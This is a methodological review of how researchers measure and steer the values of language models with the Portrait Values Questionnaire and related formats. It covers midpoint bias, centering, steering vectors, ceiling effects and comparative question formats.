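Avoiding the ends of the scale can change a conclusion about values even when no one computes a value score. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The questions covered values and opinions and included the 21 portraits of the PVQ. The models answered in their default role, without a persona, and Wightman and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer over 20 runs. They measured the agreement between a person and a model on each question as follows, then averaged over the questions:

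alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

They added an artificial model that always answers at the midpoint to see how much this score depends on how people use the scale. Such a model has no opinions, but its answers will be close to those of anyone who answers moderately. Suppose two people answer four questions with options from 1 to 5. One answers 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the other 5, 1, 5 and 1. The midpoint model's alignment is .90 with the first person and .60 with the second. If one country or social group answers more moderately than another, it will appear better aligned with this model for that reason alone.

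A model can also raise its score on average by answering with the midpoint, even without any information about the population. If people's answers are spread evenly over the five options, the average distance from the midpoint is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 options, so a model that always answers 3 has an alignment of .76. A model that always answers 5 is 2.0 options away on average and has an alignment of .60.

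Wightman and colleagues conclude that differences in extremeness do not explain their main findings, such as the closer match between models and people with more education and income. They add that extremeness could still contribute, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to answer at the midpoint. These two also have the highest average alignment of the ten models, at .746 and .717, while GPT-5.5 has the lowest at .607. The opinions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large may be closer to those of Europeans, but the formula would favor their midpoint answers even if they were not.

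Centering would not solve this problem. A model that always chooses the midpoint has centered scores of zero, so it would still be closest to people who rate all their values about equally. Correlating a person's profile with the model's would avoid this, because a correlation is undefined for a respondent who gives the same answer throughout.

### Rating levels on the Portrait Values Questionnaire

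The workplace scales cannot show whether models give value portraits high or low ratings. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to three models without steering them: Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced all three. Segerer grouped the ten values into four sets: self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition).

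ChatGPT gave the highest average ratings in all four groups. Gemini usually came second, and DeepSeek gave the lowest ratings in most groups. The gaps were largest for self-enhancement and openness and smallest for conservation. In a regression, ChatGPT's odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.6 times Gemini's (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.5). DeepSeek's ratings were lower overall than Gemini's, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

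The regression also treats ChatGPT's higher level as equal for all four groups, because it has no term that lets the difference vary. If the difference is uniform, centering would remove it. ChatGPT and Gemini would then have similar priorities, and comparing raw scores would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT puts more weight on every value. If the difference varies between groups, as the average ratings suggest, centering would remove only part of it.

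All three models rated self-transcendence clearly above openness. A general tendency to agree cannot explain this gap, because it would raise both ratings. The gap is consistent with Rozen and colleagues' centered rankings, which placed benevolence and universalism near the top. A preference for answers that sound admirable would produce the same order. DeepSeek also gave lower ratings overall, but not by nearly enough to explain its low ratings for self-enhancement.

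DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings suggest a habit missing from the usual list of response styles: treating a portrait as inapplicable to a machine. Asked about impressing others, DeepSeek replied that an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied having a personal wish to impress, but it looked for an analogy, reasoned that people judge its performance, and chose "a little like me". The two models seem to have interpreted "you" differently, so part of the difference in their power and achievement scores may reflect that interpretation rather than how much each would favor status or success in its advice.

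Models sometimes refuse to answer. In the European study, the share of refusals and other unusable answers ranged from less than 1 percent for Mistral Large to 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions, many on controversial topics, that at least one model never answered. Refusals can distort a model's mean rating if it mainly refuses items it would otherwise rate low.

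### Which of these habits centering could remove

The best-supported response pattern is a narrow range of answers around the middle of the scale. All 37 models in the audit showed it, and it appeared again in the newer models and the decision models. It is less certain for the PVQ. Rozen and colleagues found a wide spread of centered scores with the value anchor prompt, which shows that a model can use much of the scale when given a suitable prompt.

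Centering cannot correct a narrow range, because it leaves the stretch factor b in the formula rating = a + b × t. If scale use explains all of the difference in spread found in the audit, b would be about 0.79 / 1.19 = 0.66. A value that should be 1.5 points above a model's average would then be only 1.0 point above it. The values would stay in the same order, but comparing the size of their scores with people's would be misleading.

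The evidence for excess agreement is much less consistent. The bias varies in size and direction between models, and it can change with the language, the wording and the method of obtaining answers. Centering is useful here because it doesn't assume how strongly a particular model agrees, but it works fully only if the bias shifts all answers equally and keeps them within the scale. The same is true of a preference for the first answer option.

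Habits that affect only some portraits are harder to correct, and centering can spread their effects. Suppose a model lowers its ratings by two points on seven of the forty portraits because they describe ambitions that it says a machine cannot have. Its mean rating falls by 14 / 40 = 0.35 points. The centered scores of all the values whose ratings did not change then rise by 0.35, so the model appears to care more about tradition and security. A researcher would have to look at the raw ratings, or ask the model for its reasons, to find the cause.

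A constant response habit partly cancels out of a steering score, but a habit that changes with the prompt can distort it. A model that avoids the ends of the scale in its default role may use them once it is told that a value is very important. If b rises from 0.66 to 1, a value that stood 1.0 point above the model's average will stand 1.5 points above it, and the centered steering score will show a gain of half a point even though the model's priorities haven't changed.

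## How much of a measured steering effect is a general rise in ratings

The steering score uses only the target value's ratings, so it can't show whether steering made a model favor that value in particular or rate every portrait higher. A researcher who also has the other values' ratings can calculate how much of the gain is general.

### Splitting the gain

Suppose a questionnaire measures k values with the same number of items each. Steering changes the target value's raw score by t points and the raw scores of the other values by o points on average. The mean rating then changes by:

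change in the mean rating = (t + (k − 1) × o) / k

Subtracting this from t gives the change in the target's centered score:

centered gain = t − (t + (k − 1) × o) / k = (1 − 1/k) × (t − o)

The centered gain therefore depends only on how much further the target moved than the other values. The factor 1 − 1/k (.90 for ten values and .95 for nineteen) appears because centering slightly reduces the gain even when only the target changes. If the values have unequal numbers of items, the formula still holds with 1/k replaced by the target's share of the items and o by the average change over all the other items.

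The table applies the formula to three made-up results with ten values.

| What happens | Target, raw | Each other value, raw | Target, centered | Each other value, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings rise, the target's a little more | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Only the target rises | +1.5 | 0 | +1.35 | −0.15 |
| The target meets the ceiling and the others fall | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.35 | −0.15 |

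The target's raw gain is +1.5 in both the top and middle rows, but two thirds of the gain in the top row is a rise that every value shared. Centering separates these two results. However, it makes the middle and bottom rows identical, so centered scores can't show how much of the change comes from a higher rating for tradition and how much from lower ratings for the other values. In both rows, each of the other values appears to fall by 0.15. In the middle row, their raw ratings did not change, and the apparent fall comes only from subtracting a higher mean. In the bottom row, their raw ratings dropped by a full point.

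The raw changes in all ten values distinguish the three results. A researcher can also calculate the centered gain from these changes, but can't recover them from the centered gain alone.

In the ideal case under Schwartz's theory, centering leaves the target's measured gain unchanged, even though raising tradition should also raise its neighbors, conformity and security. If ten values are equally spaced around the circle and each changes in proportion to the cosine of its angle from the target, a rise of 1.5 in the target comes with rises of 1.21 in its two neighbors and 0.46 in the next pair. The values on the far side fall by matching amounts, with the opposite value down by 1.5. The ten changes add up to zero, so the mean rating stays the same and the centered gain is the full 1.5. If all ratings also rise by one point, the raw gain becomes 2.5 and the centered gain remains 1.5.

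### Adding value vectors to a model

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest raw gains on the PVQ considered here. It steers models with vectors and examines whether a model expresses a value in the same way when prompted to as when unprompted.

To build an "intrinsic" vector for a value, they had the model answer 26,334 real user questions without any instruction about values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. Han and colleagues then averaged the model's internal activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

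value vector = mean activation when the value is expressed − mean activation when it is not

They built a "prompted" vector in the same way, except that the model was instructed to prioritize the value when answering. A model processes text in a series of layers. Steering multiplies the vector by a number, called the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations at one of these layers.

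On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the intrinsic vectors raised the target value's raw PVQ score in English by 1.86 points on average, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. The centered gains also depend on the average change in the other nine values, which the tables of steering results don't report. The table in this section shows the centered gains under different assumptions about that change, using the mean of the ten raw scores for centering.

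| Average change in the other nine values | Intrinsic vectors, centered gain | Prompted vectors, centered gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a ninth of the target's gain, as on the ideal circle | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| No change | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Rises half as much as the target | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Rises as much as the target | 0 | 0 |

The same raw result could come from highly selective steering or from steering that isn't selective at all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since other tests by Han and colleagues point to some selectivity, but the questionnaire results alone aren't enough to estimate how selective the steering is.

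### Choosing the layer and strength by the raw score

A vector's effect depends on which layer a researcher adds it to and how strongly. Han and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and strength and chose among them by the raw PVQ score. They ruled out settings that lowered the model's score by five points or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

This search can favor a general rise in ratings. Suppose one setting raises the target value by 2.0 points and the others by 0.2, while a second raises the target by 2.4 and the others by 1.4. A search on raw scores selects the second setting, although its centered gain is only 0.90, compared with 1.62 for the first. The MMLU limit screens out vectors that damage the model, but it gives little protection against a general rise, because a model that rates every portrait "very much like me" may still answer exam questions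 well.

Picking the highest of many scores also favors scores that are high by chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the chosen layers lie between 12 and 15, which suggests that the search found a real property of the model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they range from layer 0 for conformity to layer 27 for self-direction, with no obvious pattern, so chance differences between settings may have decided many of those choices.

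A researcher can fix both problems by choosing the setting with the highest centered gain, or the highest raw gain minus a penalty for changes in values far from the target, and then reporting results on items that weren't used to choose it.

### Ceilings and low starting points

In one comparison by Han and colleagues, with steering strength fixed at 5, the average PVQ score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 2.92 without steering to 5.35 with the intrinsic vectors and 5.76 with the prompted ones. The prompted vectors thus raised the score 92 percent of the way to the scale's maximum of 6. If every rating is a whole number, a mean of 5.76 requires at least 76 percent of the ratings to be 6. Models usually avoid the ends of the scale, so these vectors must have changed how this model uses it.

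If the average weights the ten values equally, 2.92 is also the unsteered model's overall rating, just below "a little like me". A model that starts this low on most values has room for a general rise of about three points.

Han and colleagues found that, across several models, a value's starting score correlated with its gain at −.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −.74 for the prompted ones. They take this as evidence of a ceiling, and they attribute low gains for values such as benevolence to the fact that the models already endorsed them strongly.

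A ceiling is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The starting score is part of the gain, because gain = steered score − starting score, so the two tend to correlate negatively whatever the cause. If the steered scores were completely unrelated to the starting scores, the correlation would be:

correlation = −s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the starting scores and s₂ that of the steered scores. When they are equal, the correlation is −.71, close to both of the reported figures. The correlations do show that steering didn't add the same amount to every value, because equal gains wouldn't vary with the starting scores. But we can't tell from them whether the top of the scale limited the gains of values that started high or the vectors pushed ratings toward a similar level wherever they began.

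Near the top of the scale, a general rise in ratings can still affect centered scores. Suppose a model rates power at 2 and benevolence at 5.5, with an average of 3.8 across the ten values, and a steering vector then makes it answer 6 to everything. All ten centered scores become zero. Power's rises from −1.8 and benevolence's falls from +1.7, so the same vector would appear to succeed at making the model value power and fail at making it value benevolence.

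There are two ways to catch this. Centered scores before steering add up to zero, so if a researcher uses each of the ten values as the target in turn, the false gains and false losses cancel in the average. For a single value, the researcher can compare its gain under its own vector with its gain under the vectors for other values:

specific effect = gain under the value's own vector − average gain under the other nine vectors

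In the example, power rises by 4 points under every vector, so its specific effect is 4 − 4 = 0. Benevolence rises by 0.5 under every vector, so its specific effect is also zero. This comparison works for each value separately because the value's starting score and distance to the ceiling are the same under every vector. The researcher needs no extra vectors but must score the whole questionnaire each time, not just the target value's items.

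### A component that the prompted vectors share

The vectors themselves give some evidence of a general effect. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of .476, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average would be near 0 if prompting only strengthened each value in its own way. The differences' common direction accounted for 48 to 68 percent of their variance, so about half of what a value instruction adds to the model's activations is the same for different values, such as power and benevolence.

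If this shared component raises the rating of every portrait, it raises all ten raw scores, and centering would remove its effect. The component could then explain some or all of the 0.58 points by which the prompted vectors outperform the intrinsic ones.

Han and colleagues interpret the component differently, as a tendency to comply with the prompt. They tested this by adding the common direction while the model answered the PVQ under an instruction. The direction raised the target value when the instruction said that the model held that value, and lowered it when the instruction said that the model did not. A direction that only pushed ratings upward would have raised the target value both times. But in the main test the vectors are meant to replace the instruction, so there is no value prompt to amplify, and this experiment doesn't show what the common direction does there. One could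 find out by adding the direction alone and checking whether all ten values rise.

Han and colleagues compared their vectors for benevolence and power with other researchers' vectors for altruism and forgiveness, and the results also suggest that prompting adds something unrelated to the target.

| Vector | Similarity to altruism | Similarity to forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, intrinsic | .31 | .37 |
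| Benevolence, prompted | .42 | .39 |
| Power, intrinsic | .03 | −.21 |
| Power, prompted | .23 | .09 |

The prompted vector for power points slightly toward the vectors for altruism and forgiveness, which makes little sense for power. Han and colleagues note that those two vectors also came from persona-style prompts, so the similarity may reflect the shared method. Even so, part of a prompted vector would then encode the effect of being prompted.

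### When ratings and written answers disagree

Han and colleagues also had the models answer the PVQ-40 in their own words, and GPT-4o scored how far each answer supported the value, from 0 to 10. A model's habit of picking certain ratings should affect these scores less. The table shows the average gains for the prompted vectors on Llama 3.1 8B at two steering strengths.

| Language | Ratings (1–6), strength 2 | Own words (0–10), strength 2 | Ratings (1–6), strength 4 | Own words (0–10), strength 4 |
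|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.73 | +0.45 | +1.02 | +0.88 |
| Chinese | +1.36 | +0.41 | −1.71 | +0.52 |
| Spanish | +1.35 | +1.10 | +1.33 | +1.23 |
| French | +2.12 | +1.42 | +1.81 | +1.27 |
| Korean | +0.43 | +0.76 | −1.10 | +0.73 |

In Chinese and Korean, the stronger vectors made the model rate the target value's portraits lower but support the value more in its written answers. In English, doubling the vectors' strength reduced the gain in ratings but nearly doubled the gain in written support. The ratings therefore depend at least partly on something other than the support for the value that GPT-4o detects in the written answers.

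In most of these examples, ratings fell too far rather than rose, but the problem for scoring is the same. If the strong vectors lowered every rating in Chinese, centering would recover the selective effect. If they made the model worse at choosing among the six options, its ratings of all values would become less informative, and no subtraction could correct that. The ratings of the other nine values would help show which happened.

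The English results at strength 2 also differ greatly in size. Ratings rose by 1.73, or 35 percent of their scale's range, while scores for written answers rose by 0.45, less than 5 percent of theirs. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and written answers that already support a value have little room to score higher. Still, anyone who saw only the ratings would expect a much more noticeable change in what the model writes.

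### Dilemmas that force a trade-off

A model can rate every value highly, so Han and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which values conflict, and kept 2,973 after checking them by hand. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare a steered and an unsteered answer to each dilemma and pick the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or mark a tie.

In one dilemma, a team leader must decide whether to ask an employee with problems at home to work overtime before a deadline. The unsteered model recommends a private conversation, flexible hours and perhaps a later deadline. With the benevolence vector, the model first says the leader should not ask for overtime, then lists ways to support the employee. A general tendency to agree with statements about values wouldn't make the model take one side like this.

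The check is only partial, however, because the instructions tell the judge to consider only the target value. An answer that was warmer about benevolence would win even if it was also warmer about achievement. A fuller test would have the judge compare the answers on both conflicting values. Steering would then count as selective only if the target value gained and the other didn't gain as much.

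The verdicts also depend on the judge. Three human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini 91.5 percent of the time on whether a text expressed a value. But when Han and colleagues repeated the comparisons between steered and unsteered answers with other judge models, the overall trends stayed the same while the judges agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of about .44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

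Better evidence of selectivity comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that records power-seeking and ethical violations in the actions a model chooses. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with the vectors for two opposed values.

| Vector | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, intrinsic | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
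| Benevolence, intrinsic | −3.2% | −9.8% |

A general rise in endorsement would have moved these results in the same direction for both values. They moved in opposite directions, so the vectors must carry some information about the particular value. But the effects are small compared with the changes on the questionnaire, and the test covers only two of the ten values.

### How other steering studies measure success

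Four other studies from 2025 and 2026 score steering in different ways, and these determine whether a general rise can count as success.

| Study | How it steers | Main score | What it records about other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Vectors | Raw PVQ gain, plus verdicts by a judge model | Nothing in the PVQ gains or verdicts |
| Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* | Further training | Raw fall in the target's ratings | Average size of the changes, without direction |
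| Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry* | Vectors from several methods | Match between the vectors and the circle | Effect of steering one value on the others |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | Prompts, vectors and further training | Match between a response and a person's value profile | Their place in the profile |
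| Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* | Prompts | Presence of the target value according to a text classifier | Nothing |

None of the five uses the centered gain in a model's own questionnaire ratings as its main score.

Nie and colleagues lowered values instead of raising them. They wrote 594 descriptions of people's attitudes, turned them into about 16,000 survey questions and trained three models on the answers. The training answer was always 1 for questions about the target value, and the model's own earlier rating for questions about other values. This design discourages a general fall in ratings because the training penalizes the model for changing its other answers. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same questions with all the original ratings, which shows what the training does when no value is the target.

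Their measure of side effects is the average absolute change in the other values' ratings. Since it ignores direction, it is 0.4 if all the other ratings fall by 0.4, and also if half of them rise by 0.4 and half fall by 0.4. Only a shared fall would mean that part of the target's change is general. The measure still limits the possibilities, because the average of the signed changes can't be larger than the average of their sizes. If the target falls by D and the average absolute change is F, then with ten equally weighted values:

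0.9 × (D − F) ≤ centered fall ≤ 0.9 × (D + F)

With a fall of 3.0 in the target and an average change of 0.4 in the other values, the centered fall is between 2.34 and 3.06, so most of the effect would be specific to the target even in the worst case. The centered fall could be calculated exactly if Nie and colleagues had kept the signs of the changes.

Abootorabi and colleagues examine what happens to the other values when a model is steered toward one. Their data contain about 26,000 questions covering twenty values based on Schwartz's refined theory. Each question has one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. They compared methods that average differences in activations, as Han and colleagues do, with methods that optimize a vector until the model's output changes. Both kinds steered the target value about equally well, but only the averaging methods produced vectors that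 reflected the theory's circular arrangement of values. The similarities between those vectors had a rank correlation of up to .51 with the theoretical ones.

Methods that matched the circle better also had more of the expected side effects, with steering toward one value strengthening compatible values and weakening opposing ones. This is good evidence against a purely general effect, which would strengthen the opposing values too. The success rate for the target alone is not very informative, because the optimized vectors did about as well on it without resembling the circle.

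Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all twenty vectors from each one before comparing them. This centers activations instead of ratings, and it removes any component that the vectors share. The correlation of .51 therefore shows that the remaining parts are arranged as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how large the shared component was or what effect it would have on a questionnaire score. The match was also weaker in models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and most steering studies use these models. For one common averaging method, the correlation fell from .46 before this training to .24 after it.

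Poole and Jahanbakhsh center people's ratings, not models'. They collected PVQ answers from 959 Americans and tried to tailor a model's advice to each of 152 of them. For each question, they multiply the person's centered score for each value by its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1), then steer toward the two values with the highest products. Without centering, someone who rates everything 5 or 6 would seem to want every relevant value emphasized. They judge the advice partly by how well it reproduces the order of the person's values, and an equal rise in all values doesn't change that order.

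Abbo and Belpaeme use a classifier instead of ratings, but a general rise can still look like steering in their results. They had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 short dialogues, once with a plain request for a response and once for each of the ten values with a request to align the response with that value. The classifier then labeled whether the target value was present. The plain prompt scored .57 and the value prompts .83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

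Abbo and Belpaeme's counts show that even an ordinary reply makes the classifier find more values. It detected an average of 4.0 of the ten values in each dialogue before the model replied, and 5.5 after a reply to the plain prompt. To allow for this, they compare the value prompts with the plain prompt. The classifier found the target value in 82 percent of cases with the value prompts and 55 percent with the plain prompt.

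The remaining 27 points could still include a general effect. Any request to express a value may make a reply more earnest and opinionated, and the classifier may then detect several values in it. Running the classifier for the other nine values on the replies written for achievement, for example, would test this. If those scores also rose by 27 points, the prompt would have made the model express more values without favoring the one it named. The test would be imperfect because the classifier has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of .66 on its own test data.

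### Whether a role raises the mean rating

A direct test of inflation would give the same model the whole questionnaire with and without a role, and compare the two mean ratings. None of the results discussed so far do this. Rozen and colleagues' value anchors come close, but their published averages are centered. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models in the role of employees gave lower ratings on average than the employees did, so a role doesn't have to produce high ratings. But this compares models with people, not with the same models without a role.

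The wording of role instructions gives some reason to expect inflated ratings. Han and colleagues used five templates from earlier research to obtain their prompted vectors. One describes a person's values as scored from 1 to 6, where 6 means very important, and gives the target value a 6. Another shows a question about whether the respondent prioritizes the value, already answered "Strongly agree". Placed just before the PVQ, such an instruction gives the model an example of a top rating on a similar scale, and if the model repeats that rating throughout, its scores rise for every value.

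Han and colleagues' vectors come from the model's replies to ordinary user questions, so any influence of the number in these templates on the vectors would be indirect. The risk is greater for researchers who steer by putting the templates in front of the questionnaire. The chess instruction suggested earlier would test for this influence if it gave chess the 6. Another test could describe the target value's importance in words, without the number. If the ratings of unrelated values then fall, the number had changed how the model uses the scale.

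## Whether comparative formats recover the intended profile with less distortion

Making a model choose between statements is useful only if its choices still reflect the profile it was told to have. Researchers can check this by giving the model a persona with known scores, adding an instruction that should distort the answers, and measuring how far the scores move in each format.

### Nine models told to make a good impression

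Okada and colleagues ran this test with the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) and openness to experience. They drew 50 sets of trait scores at random, using the correlations between traits typically found in people. They turned each set into a persona described in five sentences of adjectives, with "extremely", "very" or "a bit" to show each trait's strength. Nine models from 2025 (three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) then answered as each persona.

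Each model rated 60 statements from 1 to 7 and also compared the same statements in 30 pairs matched for desirability, using the seven-point graded scale described earlier. One pair contains "respect others" and "remain calm under pressure", which both have the highest possible desirability. Another contains "cut others to pieces" and "dislike myself", which are both near the bottom of the desirability range.

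The models completed each format under two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and the other to present themselves in the best possible light. Okada and colleagues estimated the trait scores with item response theory, using the Thurstonian version for the pairs. For each format, they fitted one statistical model to the answers of all nine language models under both instructions, about 900 questionnaires in total, to put all the scores on the same scale.

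They measured distortion as the change from the honest to the good-impression instruction:

effect size = mean change across the 50 personas / standard deviation of the changes

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive effect always means a change in the desirable direction.

With ratings, all five traits moved in the desirable direction for every model. The changes were much smaller with pairs and often close to zero, although some models still showed noticeable distortion. Okada and colleagues treat an average effect of up to 0.2 as negligible, up to 0.5 as possibly acceptable, and anything larger as a reason to avoid the format. Most models were above 0.5 with ratings and below it with pairs. The effects for ratings were about as large as those in a meta-analysis of people told to fake a good impression, although the human studies used various questionnaires and scoring methods.

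The effect size also depends on how much the change varies between personas. A change of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect of 2.0, while a change of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0 gives 0.5. Random error makes the changes vary more, so a less precise format will show a smaller effect even if the average change is the same. But this can't fully explain the advantage of pairs. Okada and colleagues plotted the average profiles for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the honest and good-impression profiles were much closer together with pairs.

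The effect can also be small because the model already gives flattering answers when told to be honest, which leaves the second instruction little to change. The experiment measures how easily an instruction can distort the answers, not how much distortion is already present when the model is told to be honest.

### How much of the persona survives

To measure recovery, Okada and colleagues correlated the estimated trait scores with the scores they had assigned to the personas. They consider a correlation of .70 or more strong and one from .50 to .70 acceptable. Under the honest instruction, ratings often recovered the personas better than pairs did, but the correlation for pairs was still at least .50 for most models.

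Okada and colleagues point out that this comparison may put pairs at a disadvantage, because the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 paired answers. Each trait features in 12 ratings and 12 pairs, but every paired answer has to provide information about two traits. The standard formula for shortening a test gives a rough idea of the cost:

reliability with half the answers = reliability / (2 − reliability)

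Suppose ratings correlate .80 with the personas' intended profiles and all the inaccuracy comes from random error. The reliability is then .80² = .64, and halving the number of answers reduces it to .47. The correlation would fall to √.47 = .69 even if the format stayed the same, so a fairer test would use equal numbers of answers.

The design of the pairs may also explain some of the loss. As the example of Carla and David showed, comparisons reveal a respondent's overall level mainly when they combine an ordinary statement with a reversed one. Okada and colleagues required at least 40 percent of their pairs to be mixed in this way, and 12 of the 30 are. But all 12 contain a statement about neuroticism, the only trait for which a high score is undesirable. If neuroticism is replaced by its opposite, emotional stability, none of the pairs is mixed, because each compares two statements for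 the desirable ends of their traits or two for the undesirable ends. This is the conflict between matching and keying described earlier.

The good-impression instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction, which is the kind of change these pairs are least able to detect. The pairs therefore resist distortion partly because they are insensitive to a general rise across traits.

A format could miss the personas' overall level (their mean across the five traits) and still reach a recovery of .50 or more. With every trait scored in the desirable direction, the correlations used to generate the personas average .31, so the overall level accounts for (1 + 4 × .31) / 5 = .45 of the variance between personas. A format that captured everything else would still recover the personas at √(1 − .45) = .74.

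Centering the ratings would also have removed a rise shared by all five traits. Okada and colleagues compared the paired format only with uncentered ratings, so their results don't show how much of the improvement requires a new questionnaire.

### Why the better format depends on the purpose

Suppose three personas have assigned scores of −1, 0 and 1, and their estimated scores after the good-impression instruction are 0, 1 and 2. Every estimate is one point too high, but the correlation with the assigned scores is still perfect. Such a shift matters little to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can play different personas under one fixed instruction. That researcher may prefer ratings because they recover the personas better.

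The same shift would be a serious problem for a researcher measuring steering. The steering score compares answers given under two conditions, and a prompt that makes a model favor tradition may also make it more likely to give admirable answers. The whole one-point shift would then count as a steering effect.

Random error does less harm in this comparison because averaging reduces it. If each persona's estimated change has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average over 50 personas has a standard error of 0.7 / √50 = 0.10. Adding personas reduces this error further, but it doesn't remove a shift that affects them all. A researcher who compares averages before and after steering can therefore accept some loss of recovery. That loss is harder to accept when the aim is to describe a single persona or to find out whether a model has come to value everything more.

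These results may not apply to the PVQ, because Okada and colleagues tested personality statements, not value statements. Two of the nine models they tested also supplied the desirability ratings. Both models' ratings of a sample of 100 adjectives correlated .95 with human norms, but a new set of value statements would need its own ratings, which might differ across cultures.

### Rankings in blocks of three

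Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared the formats without assigning personas. They gave six models, all since superseded, 120 statements about the Big Five and asked how similar each statement was to the model's nature as an AI. The models either rated the statements from 1 to 7 or ranked them in blocks of three. The statements in a block described different traits and were within two points of each other on a ten-point desirability scale. The matching was looser than in Okada and colleagues' pairs, which differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

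Li and colleagues showed every block in all six orders to see whether a statement's position influenced its rank. They also regrouped the statements into five different sets of blocks. An ordinary statement scored +1 for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, while a reversed statement scored −1, 0 and +1.

Li and colleagues report a consistency index for each format, but the two measure different things. For ratings, the index is:

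consistency = 1 − |mean of ordinary items − mean of reversed items after inversion| / 7

Inverting a rating on this scale means subtracting it from 8. If p is the mean of the ordinary items and r is the mean of the reversed items before inversion, the gap is |p + r − 8|, which is twice the distance between the average of p and r and the midpoint of 4. The index is therefore closely related to the earlier agreement index, except that it doesn't show whether a model agreed or disagreed too much. The table halves the index to give the distance from the midpoint, averaged over the five traits.

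| Model | Consistency, ratings | Implied distance from the midpoint | Consistency, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .333 | 2.33 | .824 |
| GLM-4 9B | .853 | 0.51 | .784 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .777 | 0.78 | .858 |
| GPT-4o | .733 | 0.93 | .923 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .668 | 1.16 | .901 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .701 | 1.05 | .928 |

Llama 3.1 8B either endorsed or rejected most statements regardless of their direction. Rejection is plausible because a model may say that parties and friendships don't apply to an AI. Some of the gaps could also reflect differences in content. For example, all the agreeableness statements about modesty and cooperation are reversed, while most of those about trust are not.

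For rankings, the index is the share of comparisons between two statements that come out the same way across the six orders. A model that always ranks the statements in the order shown scores .50, and one that ranks them at random scores about .66 on average. For ratings, a model that answers 4 to everything scores a perfect 1, although its answers contain no information. The higher numbers for rankings therefore don't establish that rankings are more reliable, but they do show that the larger models' choices depended mostly on the statements rather than their positions.

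Li and colleagues varied the temperature only for rankings, in eleven steps from 0 to 1. The rankings were fairly robust. Most models kept the same order of traits throughout, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B became less consistent at temperatures above 0.7. Ratings might have been just as robust, so these results don't establish the abstract's claim that rankings are less affected by temperature.

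Li and colleagues also conclude that rankings separate the models better, but their plots support a narrower claim, that rankings separate the traits within each model more clearly. With ratings, conscientiousness and agreeableness scores were almost equal, while with rankings most models scored clearly higher on conscientiousness. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which stood apart from the other models with ratings, moved closer to them with rankings. Rankings may have reduced a distortion in its ratings or concealed a real difference between it and the other models. Determining which would require a known profile, like the ones Okada and colleagues assigned.

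### When the model is the judge

Comparisons can also help when a model judges values in someone else's text. Here the researcher wants to know how strongly the text expresses a value, so the judging model's own values matter only if they bias its judgment. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value. Several models scored each text from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it) in one condition, and ranked texts against each other, usually two at a time, in the other.

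A statistical model then turned the rankings into scores. For two texts with strengths A and B:

probability that A ranks above B = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

The program finds the strengths that best explain all the rankings for a value and rescales them to a range of −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues compared both sets of scores with ValueNet, a collection of texts in which people labeled the values each text supports or opposes.

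| Measure | Direct ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Largest difference between models, in points | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips between models | 48% | 29% |
| Change after rewording the prompt, in points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Correct sign according to human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Correct order of two texts according to human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

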